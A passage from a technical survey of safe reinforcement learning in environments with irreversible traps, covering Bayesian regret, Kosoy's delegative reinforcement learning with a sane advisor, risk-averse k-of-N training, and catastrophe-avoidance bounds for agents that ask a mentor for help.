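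*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) expands a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states, but the comparator is still restricted. The paper states that no algorithm can hope to find safe policies that it could reach only by trying possibly unsafe ones. For example, a bicycle is safe standing still with the rider's feet on the ground, and safe at speed, but it falls over if ridden very slowly. A learner that starts at rest and speeds up gradually would have to pass through the unsafe speeds to reach the safe higher ones, so it never reaches them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly proves near-optimality only over the policies connected to the initial safe set, a standard that a learner can meet without ever riding the bicycle.

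## Bayesian regret with discounting

Bayesian regret averages an agent's regret over all the worlds it might be in, weighted by their prior probabilities. The comparator starts from the beginning in each world, so the full loss from a wrong lever pull counts as regret. This average depends on the probability p that the world is good, which the safe comparators of the previous section and asymptotic optimality both ignore. The safe comparators never press the button, even if it is almost certain to give a reward, while asymptotic optimality requires an agent to press it eventually, even if it almost certainly leads to ruin.

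### Averaging over possible worlds

Let w(μ) be the prior probability of environment μ, and let both values be normalised and measured from the initial state with discount factor γ. The Bayesian regret of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi,\gamma)=\sum_{\mu}w(\mu)\big[V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}\big]=\sum_{\mu}w(\mu)V^{*}_{\mu}-\sum_{\mu}w(\mu)V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent's policy does not affect the first sum on the right. The second sum is the agent's expected reward under the prior, so the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes this expected reward, also minimizes Bayesian regret.

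Bayesian regret therefore ranks agents exactly as expected reward does. It also adds a zero point, at which the agent lost nothing by not knowing which world it was in. This zero point depends on how the designer describes the problem. Suppose the good and bad button worlds are merged into a single world where pressing the button gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The comparator for that world is chosen with knowledge of p but not of how the button will turn out, so at p = 0.9 an agent that presses has zero regret. Its expected reward is 0.9 under either description.

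*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes this as a difference between epistemic uncertainty, which an agent should reduce by learning, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it can only take into account. Kosoy's example is a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent enters a password of n random bits. With 20 bits there are about a million possible passwords, and no method works better than guessing. Kosoy proposes counting the password as aleatoric, so that a regret bound does not penalise the agent for failing to infer it.

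### Learning as the horizon grows

Kosoy defines learning by what happens as γ approaches 1. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that preceded the 2019 paper, a class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(\gamma)-V^{\pi_\gamma}_{\mu}(\gamma)\to 0\quad\text{as }\gamma\to 1,\ \text{for every }\mu\text{ in the class}$$

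For a countable class in which every world has positive prior probability, regret goes to zero in every world exactly when the family's Bayesian regret, BR, goes to zero. If regret vanishes in every world, so does its average under the prior. Conversely, regret is never negative, so the regret in a world μ with prior probability w(μ) is at most BR/w(μ), which vanishes if BR does.

So if any family of policies learns the class, the Bayes-optimal family does too, because its Bayesian regret is at least as low. Kosoy calls this a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents, because an agent that maximizes its average performance over the worlds in the class also does well in whichever one is real. Kosoy also proves that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. An unlearnable countable class must therefore contain a finite subset, such as the two lever worlds, that no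 agent can learn.

Most regret theory instead evaluates a single policy over longer and longer horizons, which is a stricter test. Suppose an agent can retire once. It earns nothing until then, and if it retires after n steps, it receives 1 − 1/n per step forever. An agent that retires after 100 steps loses about 1% of the achievable reward over very long horizons, and one that never retires loses all of it. No single policy has vanishing regret here, even though the agent knows the rules completely. A family of policies can achieve vanishing regret by retiring later when the horizon is longer, after about 100 steps for a horizon of 10,000 and about 1,000 for a horizon of a million.

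The difference caused confusion in the comments under Kosoy's essay, in which the agent relies on an advisor who usually avoids traps but has some chance of entering one. A reader named Tom argued that a positive probability of falling into a trap implies linear regret, so the essay's guarantee had to mean something else. Kosoy replied that Tom was thinking of a fixed policy. If such a policy has probability p of entering a trap, its regret over t steps is at least of order pt. In the essay, both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on t, and the probability p(t) of entering the trap goes to zero as t grows, so p(t)·t is sublinear. For example, if p(t) is 1/√t, the risk is 1% over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million, and the expected losses are about 100 and 1,000 steps' worth of reward.

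Kosoy added that the choice between geometric discounting and a sharp cut-off at t makes no essential difference. The horizon does matter in practice, because somebody has to choose it before the agent starts. If an agent tuned for 10,000 steps takes its 1% risk and then runs for a million, its expected loss from the trap is about 10,000 steps' worth of reward, ten times the expected loss of an agent tuned for the longer run. The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper has the same limitation, since its parameters depend on the target γ.

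### The button's regret never reaches zero

An agent facing the wage and the button can choose only when to press, if at all. Let x be the share of total discount weight that remains when it presses, so x is 1 if it presses at once and 0 if it never does. Its regret is (1−x)/2 in the good world and x/2 in the bad one, and its Bayesian regret is

$$\frac{p(1-x)+(1-p)x}{2}$$

Bayesian regret is linear in x, so its minimum is at an endpoint and equals min(p, 1−p)/2. Pressing at a random time cannot lower it. This minimum does not depend on γ, so a longer horizon does not help, and the pair of worlds is unlearnable unless p is 0 or 1. With two levers, where p is the probability that lever a is the good one, the minimum is min(p, 1−p), which is twice as high because the wrong lever loses a full unit per step.

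| Probability that the world is good | Best choice | Lowest Bayesian regret | Chance of permanent ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Keep the wage | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.49 | Keep the wage | 0.245 | 0 |
| 0.51 | Press at once | 0.245 | 49% |
| 0.9 | Press at once | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.999 | Press at once | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

An agent that presses at p = 0.9, with a 10% chance of ruin, has the same Bayesian regret as one that keeps its wage at p = 0.1, with no chance of ruin. When p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the choice that minimizes regret changes from keeping the wage to pressing. This raises the chance of ruin from zero to 49%, but the lowest achievable regret is the same at both values of p.

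A class with traps is learnable if the agent can find out about each trap before it has to decide, while losing only a bounded amount of reward. Suppose the button comes with a manual that shows which world the agent is in, and the agent earns nothing during the ten steps it takes to read it. An agent that reads the manual first always makes the right choice and loses only the reward from those ten steps. This loss vanishes as γ approaches 1, so regret has no floor and the two worlds become learnable, although the button is as dangerous as before.

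### How a short horizon hides a trap

Whether an agent that minimizes Bayesian regret reads the manual depends on γ. At p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, reading it has a regret of about 0.09, compared with 0.05 for pressing the button without reading. The agent therefore skips the manual and takes a 10% risk of ruin that it could have avoided. At γ = 0.999, reading has a regret of about 0.009 and is clearly better. The two choices are equally good when the effective horizon is about 185 steps.

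This happens because discounting limits how much a trap can count. In unscaled terms, losing 1 per step for ever is a loss of 1/(1−γ), or 100 units at γ = 0.99, the same as losing everything for one effective horizon. Kosoy estimates the normalised loss from a non-fatal error at no more than roughly (1−γ) times a constant that depends on the environment, while the loss from a trap stays the same size as γ approaches 1. For an agent that would otherwise earn 1 per step, ten steps without reward and a permanent halving of its reward compare as follows:

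| γ | Effective horizon | Loss from ten steps without reward | Loss from halving the reward for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.096 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

At γ = 0.9, delaying all income by ten steps is worse than permanently halving it. The trap is clearly distinguishable from an ordinary error only when the horizon is much longer than any recovery time.

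Disasters that come late barely affect discounted value. With γ = 0.99, all rewards after step 1,000 together make up about 0.004% of the total value. An agent that knows its world perfectly would accept certain ruin at step 1,000 in return for an extra reward of 0.01 now. This choice adds no regret, because the comparator uses the same discount factor and makes the same choice.

### An agent that tries early and then stops

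Cohen and colleagues use a small example to show how a Bayesian agent can explore at first and later stop exploring permanently. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible step i, so there is a 1/4 chance that the second action gives 1 from the start. The discount factor is 0.9.

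If the agent never tries the second action, its value is 0.5. If it tries once at the start, keeps to that action if it pays and otherwise goes back to the safe one, its value is

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875$$

A Bayes-optimal agent must therefore explore early in its life. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. Every start date up to step 100 is ruled out, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another try would be worth at most

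$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455$$

which is below the 0.5 from the safe action. Repeating the safe action reveals nothing, so the calculation never changes and the agent never explores again. If the second action starts to pay at step 200, the agent misses half a unit per step for the rest of its life.

This agent is not asymptotically optimal. Its regret from the start is almost unaffected, because with γ = 0.9 everything after step 200 has less than a billionth of the total weight. The same arithmetic shows that the agent gives up after any failed try at step t if t + 2 is greater than 1/(1−γ). This first happens at step 9 with γ = 0.9 and at about step 1,000 with γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the agent keeps trying for longer and eventually finds any prize with a fixed start date. The class is therefore learnable in Kosoy's sense, even though the agent can stop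 too soon at each fixed γ.

A failed try in this example loses only one step's wage, so the agent stops because it is impatient, not because trying is dangerous. Danger can also stop a Bayesian agent. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable that Hutter's agent AIXI may decide further exploration is not worth the risk. But AIXI stops before a disaster only if its prior assigns the disaster a high enough probability.

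### Everything rests on the prior

Leike and Hutter objected in 2015 that an agent's prior can make almost any behaviour Bayes-optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds that an unlucky or adversarial prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and therefore concludes that measures of optimality or intelligence that depend on a prior are "entirely subjective". For instance, an agent that starts out nearly certain that any change to its routine leads to permanent zero reward will never make one, and so never finds out that it was wrong. In the button example, an agent with p = 0.01 keeps its wage and an agent with p = 0.99 presses. Each has the lowest possible Bayesian regret under its own prior, and neither can collect evidence beforehand that would settle which prior was better.

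Pareto optimality doesn't require a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But the thesis shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the criterion can't be used to choose between policies there.

The seriousness of the objection depends on whether the class is learnable. If it is, the Bayes-optimal family has vanishing regret in every world for any prior that gives each world positive probability, and a bad prior only slows learning. If the class contains the two button worlds, the prior's effect is permanent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes a related criticism of AIXI. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but this only means that it does well on average over a large collection of possible universes, whereas people live in just one.

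Kosoy replies that no method avoids the need for prior knowledge. If the same action is a trap in some worlds and necessary for high reward in others, and nothing distinguishes these worlds beforehand, then the designer's knowledge limits what any agent can guarantee. For tasks that people can already do, Kosoy notes in the 2019 paper, somebody has the necessary knowledge, and the difficulty is to transfer it to the machine. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests judging an agent by the beliefs the designer holds after all their experience, instead of by a simple all-purpose prior. This standard is sensible, but an agent that adopts a designer's mistaken p of 0.9 will press, so it does not protect anyone from a designer who is confidently wrong.

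Low average regret is also compatible with disaster in an unlikely world. The 2019 paper first bounds an agent's regret averaged over N equally likely hypotheses. Since regret is never negative, the regret under any one hypothesis is at most N times the average. With 100 hypotheses and an average regret of 0.001, regret in the worst world is at most 0.1. With 1,000 hypotheses, the same average could come from perfect play in 999 worlds and complete ruin in the last. Under an unequal prior, the factor N becomes 1/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior probability of world μ. For a world with prior probability one in a million, the average must therefore be below one in a million to rule out complete ruin.

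### Giving bad worlds more weight

A more cautious criterion can give the bad worlds more weight than their probability. Cohen and colleagues list several earlier proposals, which maximize the lowest expected reward consistent with the data, maximize the probability of avoiding the minimum reward, limit the variance of the reward, or penalize risk.

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use a measure called k-of-N. Their algorithm trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict rewards. The networks agree on familiar inputs and tend to disagree on new ones, so the spread of their predictions represents the agent's uncertainty. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

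1. It draws N reward functions from the ensemble.
2. It adjusts the policy to do better under the average of the k functions that are worst for it.

When k = N, the measure is the ordinary average. As N grows with k fixed, it approaches the worst case. If k/N stays fixed at, say, 10% while N grows, it approaches the average over the worst 10% of possibilities, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

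The button fits this scheme if pressing it leads to a second room with unknown pay. With p = 0.9, N = 10 and k = 1, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten sampled worlds is bad, so pressing is worth only 0.35 on this measure and the agent keeps its wage of 0.5. With k = 2, pressing is worth 0.54, so the agent presses. An agent maximizing the ordinary average presses whenever p is above 0.5, but the 1-of-10 measure raises that threshold to about 0.93. An agent that refuses at p = 0.9 gives up an expected 0.4 per step in return for a certain wage.

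The caution comes from applying the measure to reward. Applying it to regret would not help, because refusing the button in the good world produces a regret of 1/2, the same as ruin in the bad world. At p = 0.9, a regret of this size is nine times as likely after refusing as after pressing, so concentrating on the largest regrets never makes refusal look better than pressing.

In the simplest experiment, an agent sees 60,000 images of handwritten digits and receives a reward of 1 for choosing the action that matches the digit. An eleventh action always gives 0.25. The agent then sees pictures of clothing or letters, which match no digit. A policy based on a single network picks the eleventh action for fewer than 2% of the clothing images. The k-of-N policies act cautiously more often as k/N falls, and the same pattern appears in harder tasks, up to a small driving simulation that requires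 planning.

Part of this improvement must come from better beliefs rather than risk aversion. An agent that thought all ten digits equally likely would value a guess at 0.1 and take the 0.25 even if it maximized the ordinary average. The single network fails because it is confident about images unlike any it has seen. Mohammedalamen and colleagues study uncertainty only about rewards and leave uncertainty about the effects of actions for future work. Their agent stops learning after training, so the experiments show caution in unfamiliar situations but do not test safe exploration.

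### What to do when traps cannot be ruled out

In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret relative to some natural prior. Given the regret floor in the button example, such a prior cannot give positive probability to both button worlds unless the agent has some safe way to tell them apart. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* says that neither classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's extension of it to imprecise probabilities, has a good account of what an agent should do in environments that may contain traps.

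*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* divides the problem in two. First, it is unclear what learning and its speed should mean for an unlearnable class. Second, even if one settles for Bayes-optimality, approximating the best policy is NP-hard, including in cases with only a few deterministic hypotheses and few states. Kosoy suggests three lines of research.

One proposal is to build "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs and observe their output as well as act on the outside world. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so an agent can learn about computation by trial and error. It can then use this knowledge to plan better in the outside world, where trial and error may be fatal. Another proposal is to look for efficient algorithms that come provably close to the Bayes-optimal policy, as computer scientists have done for other NP-hard problems. Kosoy does not know whether this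 is realistic, since planning with traps might belong to an even harder class of problems. Both proposals concern computation, so even if they succeeded fully, the agent would still press the button at p = 0.9 and have a Bayesian regret of 0.05.

The third proposal, the Expanding Safety Envelope, measures regret against the best policy restricted to safe actions that the agent can discover without ever taking an action it does not yet know to be safe. It resembles the expanding safe sets of Turchetta and of Roderick, but it derives safety from the agent's prior over environments instead of assuming that nearby or similar states behave alike. Kosoy points out that an agent with a rich prior can never be completely sure that a new action is safe, and that guaranteeing any kind of optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risky actions is probably intractable.

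According to a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, people handle the same problem by looking for an easy experiment that would support or weaken their suspicion of a trap without setting it off, such as poking an unidentified object with a stick. The reader acknowledged that this works only in a world regular enough for a harmless test to provide evidence about the harmful case. The manual makes the button world regular in this sense, and without it the agent has no harmless test to run.

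## Delegative reinforcement learning: regret against the best policy with an advisor's help

An agent facing the button needs a harmless way to find out which world it is in, so Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets it hand single decisions to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Regret is still measured against the best policy for the true environment, followed from the start, so it includes the full loss from a wrong lever pull. Kosoy proves that regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, even in worlds with traps, if the advisor meets two conditions. Clouse studied agents that "ask for help" in 1997, but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for them.

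### What counts as a sane advisor

At each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the next state. The agent knows the reward in every state but not how its actions change the state.

The two conditions on the advisor use two sets of actions. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the best normalised value the agent can still obtain after taking action a in state s.

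- An action is safe if it maximises the limit of Q as γ approaches 1, which means that it doesn't enter a trap.
- An action is long-run optimal if it maximises Q itself for every γ above some threshold below 1.

Every long-run optimal action is safe, but not every safe action is optimal. In the good button world, working for one more step is safe because the button will still be there, but only pressing is optimal. In the bad world, working is the only safe action, so it is also the optimal one.

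An advisor is ε-sane if, in every state, it takes only safe actions and takes some long-run optimal action with probability above ε. With ε = 0.1, the advisor may make recoverable mistakes on almost 90% of steps.

An agent that always delegates can therefore do badly. Suppose one arm of a ten-armed bandit gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. No arm is a trap, so an advisor that chooses at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegates to this advisor gets an average reward of 0.1 per step, and its normalised regret is 0.9 however close γ is to 1. To do well, the agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and then find the best of them itself. It can then do far better than its advisor, which a criterion that compares it only with a mentor would not require.

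### How the agent decides when to delegate

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the advisor, giving the probability of every next state and of every action the advisor might take. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. As in Thompson sampling, it draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it, here for an interval of L steps.
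2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action in this state under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the agent takes the action itself. Otherwise, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs from the next state and, if it delegated, from the advisor's choice.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates if no action passes.

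The check works because a sane advisor never takes an unsafe action, so any action the advisor might take under the true hypothesis is safe. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it requires that the advisor might take the action under all of them.

The agent can know that an action is safe in a state where it has never seen the advisor act. Suppose a building has a thousand doors, and either all the red ones or all the green ones are traps. Once the agent has watched the advisor go through a green door, it knows that every green door is safe.

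The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates only if the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy shows that each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least order ηε in expectation. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

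Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep blocking an action while each delegation revealed almost nothing. Discarding such hypotheses lets the agent take what Kosoy calls "calculated risks". The agent could discard the true hypothesis, and the check may then no longer keep the agent out of traps. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N−1), or 9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.01.

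### The levers and the button with an advisor

In the two-lever example, a sane advisor must pull the good lever, since the other one leads to a trap. Suppose the agent draws the hypothesis that lever a is good. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor would never pull a, so the agent delegates. The advisor pulls the good lever, which rules out one hypothesis. After this one delegation, the agent keeps pulling the same lever and has zero regret in both worlds.

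The button example takes longer because a sane advisor in the good world doesn't have to press the button right away. Suppose the advisor presses with probability 0.2 in the good world and never presses in the bad one. The agent initially considers the two worlds equally likely, and η is 0.01. When the agent draws the bad hypothesis, it chooses to work, which is safe in both worlds. When it draws the good hypothesis, it would prefer to press, but pressing is unsafe if the bad hypothesis is true, so it delegates to the advisor.

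If the advisor presses, the world must be good, and the agent receives 1 per step from then on. Each time the advisor works instead, the odds of the good world fall by a fifth. After 21 such delegations, the probability of the good world is below 1% and the agent discards it. In the bad world, the agent loses nothing, because the advisor earned the wage on every delegated step. In the good world, the advisor has a 0.9% chance of working 21 times in a row, in which case the agent keeps its wage forever with a regret of 1/2. With η = 0.001, the agent discards the good world only after 31 delegations, and the chance of missing it falls to about 0.1%.

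Bayesian regret no longer has a positive lower bound in this example, but only because the advisor knows which world it is in and the agent doesn't. An advisor without this knowledge could not be sane in both worlds, because sometimes pressing would lead it into a trap in the bad world, and never pressing would mean never taking the optimal action in the good one.

### How long the horizon has to be

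Kosoy first bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses. With A actions and an unknown constant C, the average is at most

$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{L}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)L\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)L\ln N}{\eta^{2}}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+A\Big)\right)$$

The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and the second covers recoverable losses carried over from one interval to the next. The third covers the loss from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the fourth covers the loss connected with delegating.

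The quantity t̄ is the largest rate at which any state's value changes with the discount factor, between the chosen γ and 1, averaged over hypotheses. It measures how much a recoverable error can reduce the agent's reward. For example, if the agent must take nine unrewarded steps to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, its value is γ⁹, whose rate of change approaches 9 as γ approaches 1.

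Short intervals make the second term large, while long ones make the third and fourth large. A high threshold increases the risk of discarding the truth, and a low one increases the number of delegations. Kosoy balances these effects by making η shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4) and L grow like (1−γ)^(−1/4). For γ close enough to 1, regret under each hypothesis is then below

$$C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},\qquad \Xi=\left(N^{6}\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+A\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}$$

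With probability approaching 1 as γ approaches 1, the number of delegations grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the total number of delegations rises about tenfold, so the agent delegates on a much smaller share of its steps.

With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9, Ξ is about 146. Normalised regret can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information. Leaving out C, the bound falls below 1 only when the effective horizon exceeds about 460 million steps. Kosoy's formulas then give the following values:

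| Effective horizon | Regret bound, leaving out C | Interval L | Threshold η | Expected delegations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 6,100 |
| 4.6 trillion | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 61,000 |
| 46,000 trillion | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 610,000 |

The delegation figures are averages over the hypotheses, for an idealised version of the algorithm that never discards the true hypothesis. The real algorithm behaves the same way except with a probability of order ηN. The 2019 paper leaves the constant in the regret bound as C, but according to *More precise regret bound for DRL*, a forum post on the same approach, it can be made explicit.

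The number of hypotheses has the greatest effect on these figures. The bound becomes informative at a horizon of about 8,900 steps with two hypotheses instead of ten, and at about 9 × 10¹⁴ steps with a hundred. The number of states does not appear in Kosoy's theorem, although Plaut and colleagues write that the bound grows linearly with it. More states can still increase t̄ if they lengthen the recovery from a mistake, and Kosoy leaves a bound in terms of states and actions for future work.

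The long horizons are partly due to loose bounds in the proof, since the agent with two levers has no regret at any horizon. But the paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how the algorithm performs on a problem too large to work out by hand.

### An advisor who never errs

The theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set η and L for a particular γ before the agent starts. The restriction to finite sets is partly there to allow an explicit rate. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier forum version, also covers countably many hypotheses. Regret still goes to zero in every world as γ approaches 1, but there is no rate for the whole class.

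The assumptions about the advisor are harder to relax, though Kosoy had already weakened them once. The preceding essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. Total regret grew like the horizon to the power 2/3 in that setting, where only the advisor could see the rewards, compared with 3/4 for a merely sane advisor.

A sane advisor must still avoid every trap, which is especially demanding when waiting is dangerous. Suppose a bomb has a 1% chance of exploding on each step until someone disarms it, and an explosion ends all reward. Waiting one step loses 1% of long-run value even as γ approaches 1, so the only safe action is to disarm the bomb at once, and a sane advisor must already know how. Kosoy acknowledges that this assumption is unrealistic for humans and makes the model unsuitable for studying how AI could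 prevent catastrophes. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, mentions a later variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that its advisor could not.

The forum version also considers "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal are no longer reliable. The advisor then needs to be sane only in uncorrupted states, and its actions must never lead out of them. The agent must also always have an action that is certain to keep it uncorrupted and sacrifices almost no long-run value. Under these conditions, regret is again of order (1−γ)^(1/4).

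The agent may discard the true hypothesis and then take an action that leads to corruption of its reward or advice. The theorem shows that the expected loss from such an error vanishes as γ approaches 1, but it does not rule out the error at any fixed γ. MIRI therefore slightly overstates the result when it describes it as ensuring that nobody ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice.

### Does the proof assume the traps away?

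Michael Cohen, whose theorem on asymptotically optimal agents appeared above, questioned the forum version in a comment. One step of its proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, and discards any it cannot reach. Cohen pointed out that this might leave only one state, and thought the result applied only to ergodic environments. Nobody replied to the comment on that page.

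The objection seems mistaken. The proof requires only that the agent can reach every state, whereas ergodicity requires that it can also get back from every state. Kosoy's two-lever world is not ergodic, but it meets the proof's requirement because the agent can reach the trap by pulling the wrong lever, even though it cannot leave. The reachability assumption also appears only in a step about corrupt states, and the main theorem of the 2019 paper does not make it. That theorem relies on the advisor's sanity to keep the agent out of traps and does not assume that there are none.

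Cohen also questioned the forum version's claim that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic settings. He was right, since the bounds for communicating MDPs don't require episodes, and the claim does not appear in the 2019 paper.

### Trial runs instead of an advisor

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) lets the learner request a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and receives a roll-out, a record of what happens when something or someone follows that policy from the current state. With two levers, the learner could request a roll-out of pulling lever a and see from the rewards whether a was the good one. The helper need not know which actions are safe, but must be able to carry out the trial without committing the learner to its result. A faithful simulator could do this, but Kosoy's main examples are tasks that have no such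 simulator.

Maillard and co-authors studied multichain MDPs, which can contain several separate regions that the agent can never leave after entering. For a large class of these MDPs, their algorithm has what they call active regret of order √T and requests only about log T steps of roll-outs. Ignoring constants, this means 1,000 units of active regret and 14 roll-out steps when T is one million. Kosoy's rates give about 32,000 units of total regret and 32 delegations for an effective horizon of the same length. In small grid worlds, the roll-out algorithm outperformed R-Max and UCRL, which explore without help.

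In this comparison, the constants matter more than the powers of T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that both of Maillard's bounds depend on roughly how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of roll-outs become linear in T, so the guarantee is weakest in environments where a single action can do the most damage. Kosoy's bound has no such term, because a sane advisor never takes a ruinous action.

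## Minimising the total probability of catastrophe

The bounds of Kosoy and of Maillard and co-authors measure lost reward, so ruin counts only as a large loss. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues leave out reward and score an agent on its chance of finishing the whole run without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to something much larger. The agent can again ask a mentor for help, but it no longer needs a list of hypotheses about the world.

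### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t, such as an X-ray or the view from a car, and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that this step causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The steps need not be independent, because each payoff is conditional on there being no earlier catastrophe.

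Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, where π^m is the mentor's policy:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, regret is 0.04.

A wrong lever pull has a payoff of 0, so the agent's product of payoffs is 0 however well it acts afterwards. Its regret against a mentor who knows the levers is then 1, the highest possible value. In the button example, suppose that ruin in the bad world is the only catastrophe and that the mentor never presses the button in that world.

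| What the agent does | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Presses at once | 0 | 1 |
| Works for n steps, then presses | 0 | 1 |
| Never presses | 0 | 0 |

Refusing is never worse than pressing, whatever the prior probability that the world is good.

Both products use the inputs the agent actually encountered, so the formula, like asymptotic optimality, may not penalise the agent for getting into a worse position. Suppose a self-driving car turns onto an icy mountain road where even the mentor would have a 20% chance of crashing. The turn itself causes no crash, so its payoff is 1, and from then on the formula evaluates the mentor on the same icy road.

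### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Suppose an agent makes an error on 100 of 10,000 steps, and each error has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its chance of survival is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, even though its average loss of 0.0001 per step looks excellent by the usual standard.

In a longer run of a million steps, the agent makes 1,000 errors if their number grows like √T. Its average loss falls to 0.00001 per step, while its chance of survival falls to about 0.004%. Regret measured by adding up these losses is sublinear, even though catastrophe becomes almost certain.

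Taking the geometric mean of the payoffs does not solve the problem. In the run of 10,000 steps, the geometric mean is about 0.9999, although the agent survives just over a third of the time. Plaut and colleagues make this point about a 2023 result by Barman and co-authors, which implies that the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero but not that the total does.

The criterion is therefore subconstant regret, which means that the expected value of R_T itself must go to zero as T grows, in the worst case over payoff functions and mentors.

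With a mentor who never errs, regret can only rise during a run. But the final total is lower when the planned run is longer, as with Kosoy's families of policies, because an agent with longer to act is more careful from the first step.

The agent must therefore know T in advance. The successor paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, states that standard doubling tricks remove this requirement. These tricks restart the algorithm with a planned length of, say, 1,000 steps, then 2,000, then 4,000. That works for sublinear regret, but it doesn't seem to work for subconstant regret, because the risk from the first stage stays in the total. A very long first stage could make the total small, but the total would not go to zero as the run continued.

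### What the agent has to go on

The agent never observes its payoffs. A driver who gets home safely knows that no crash happened, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. Close calls sometimes hint at the risk, but the model leaves them out.

All feedback comes from the mentor, who has a fixed policy and need not be optimal. When the agent asks, it sees the mentor's action for the current input and receives that action's payoff, so that step is exactly as safe as the mentor's action. The number of queries must be sublinear in T, so the agent asks on a shrinking share of its steps.

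To act without asking, the agent has to apply old answers to new inputs. The assumption that allows this is local generalization. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side compares the mentor's action for x with the mentor's action for x′, both taken at x. The right side is L times the distance between the inputs. For example, suppose the mentor has said what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, reusing the mentor's answer changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point.

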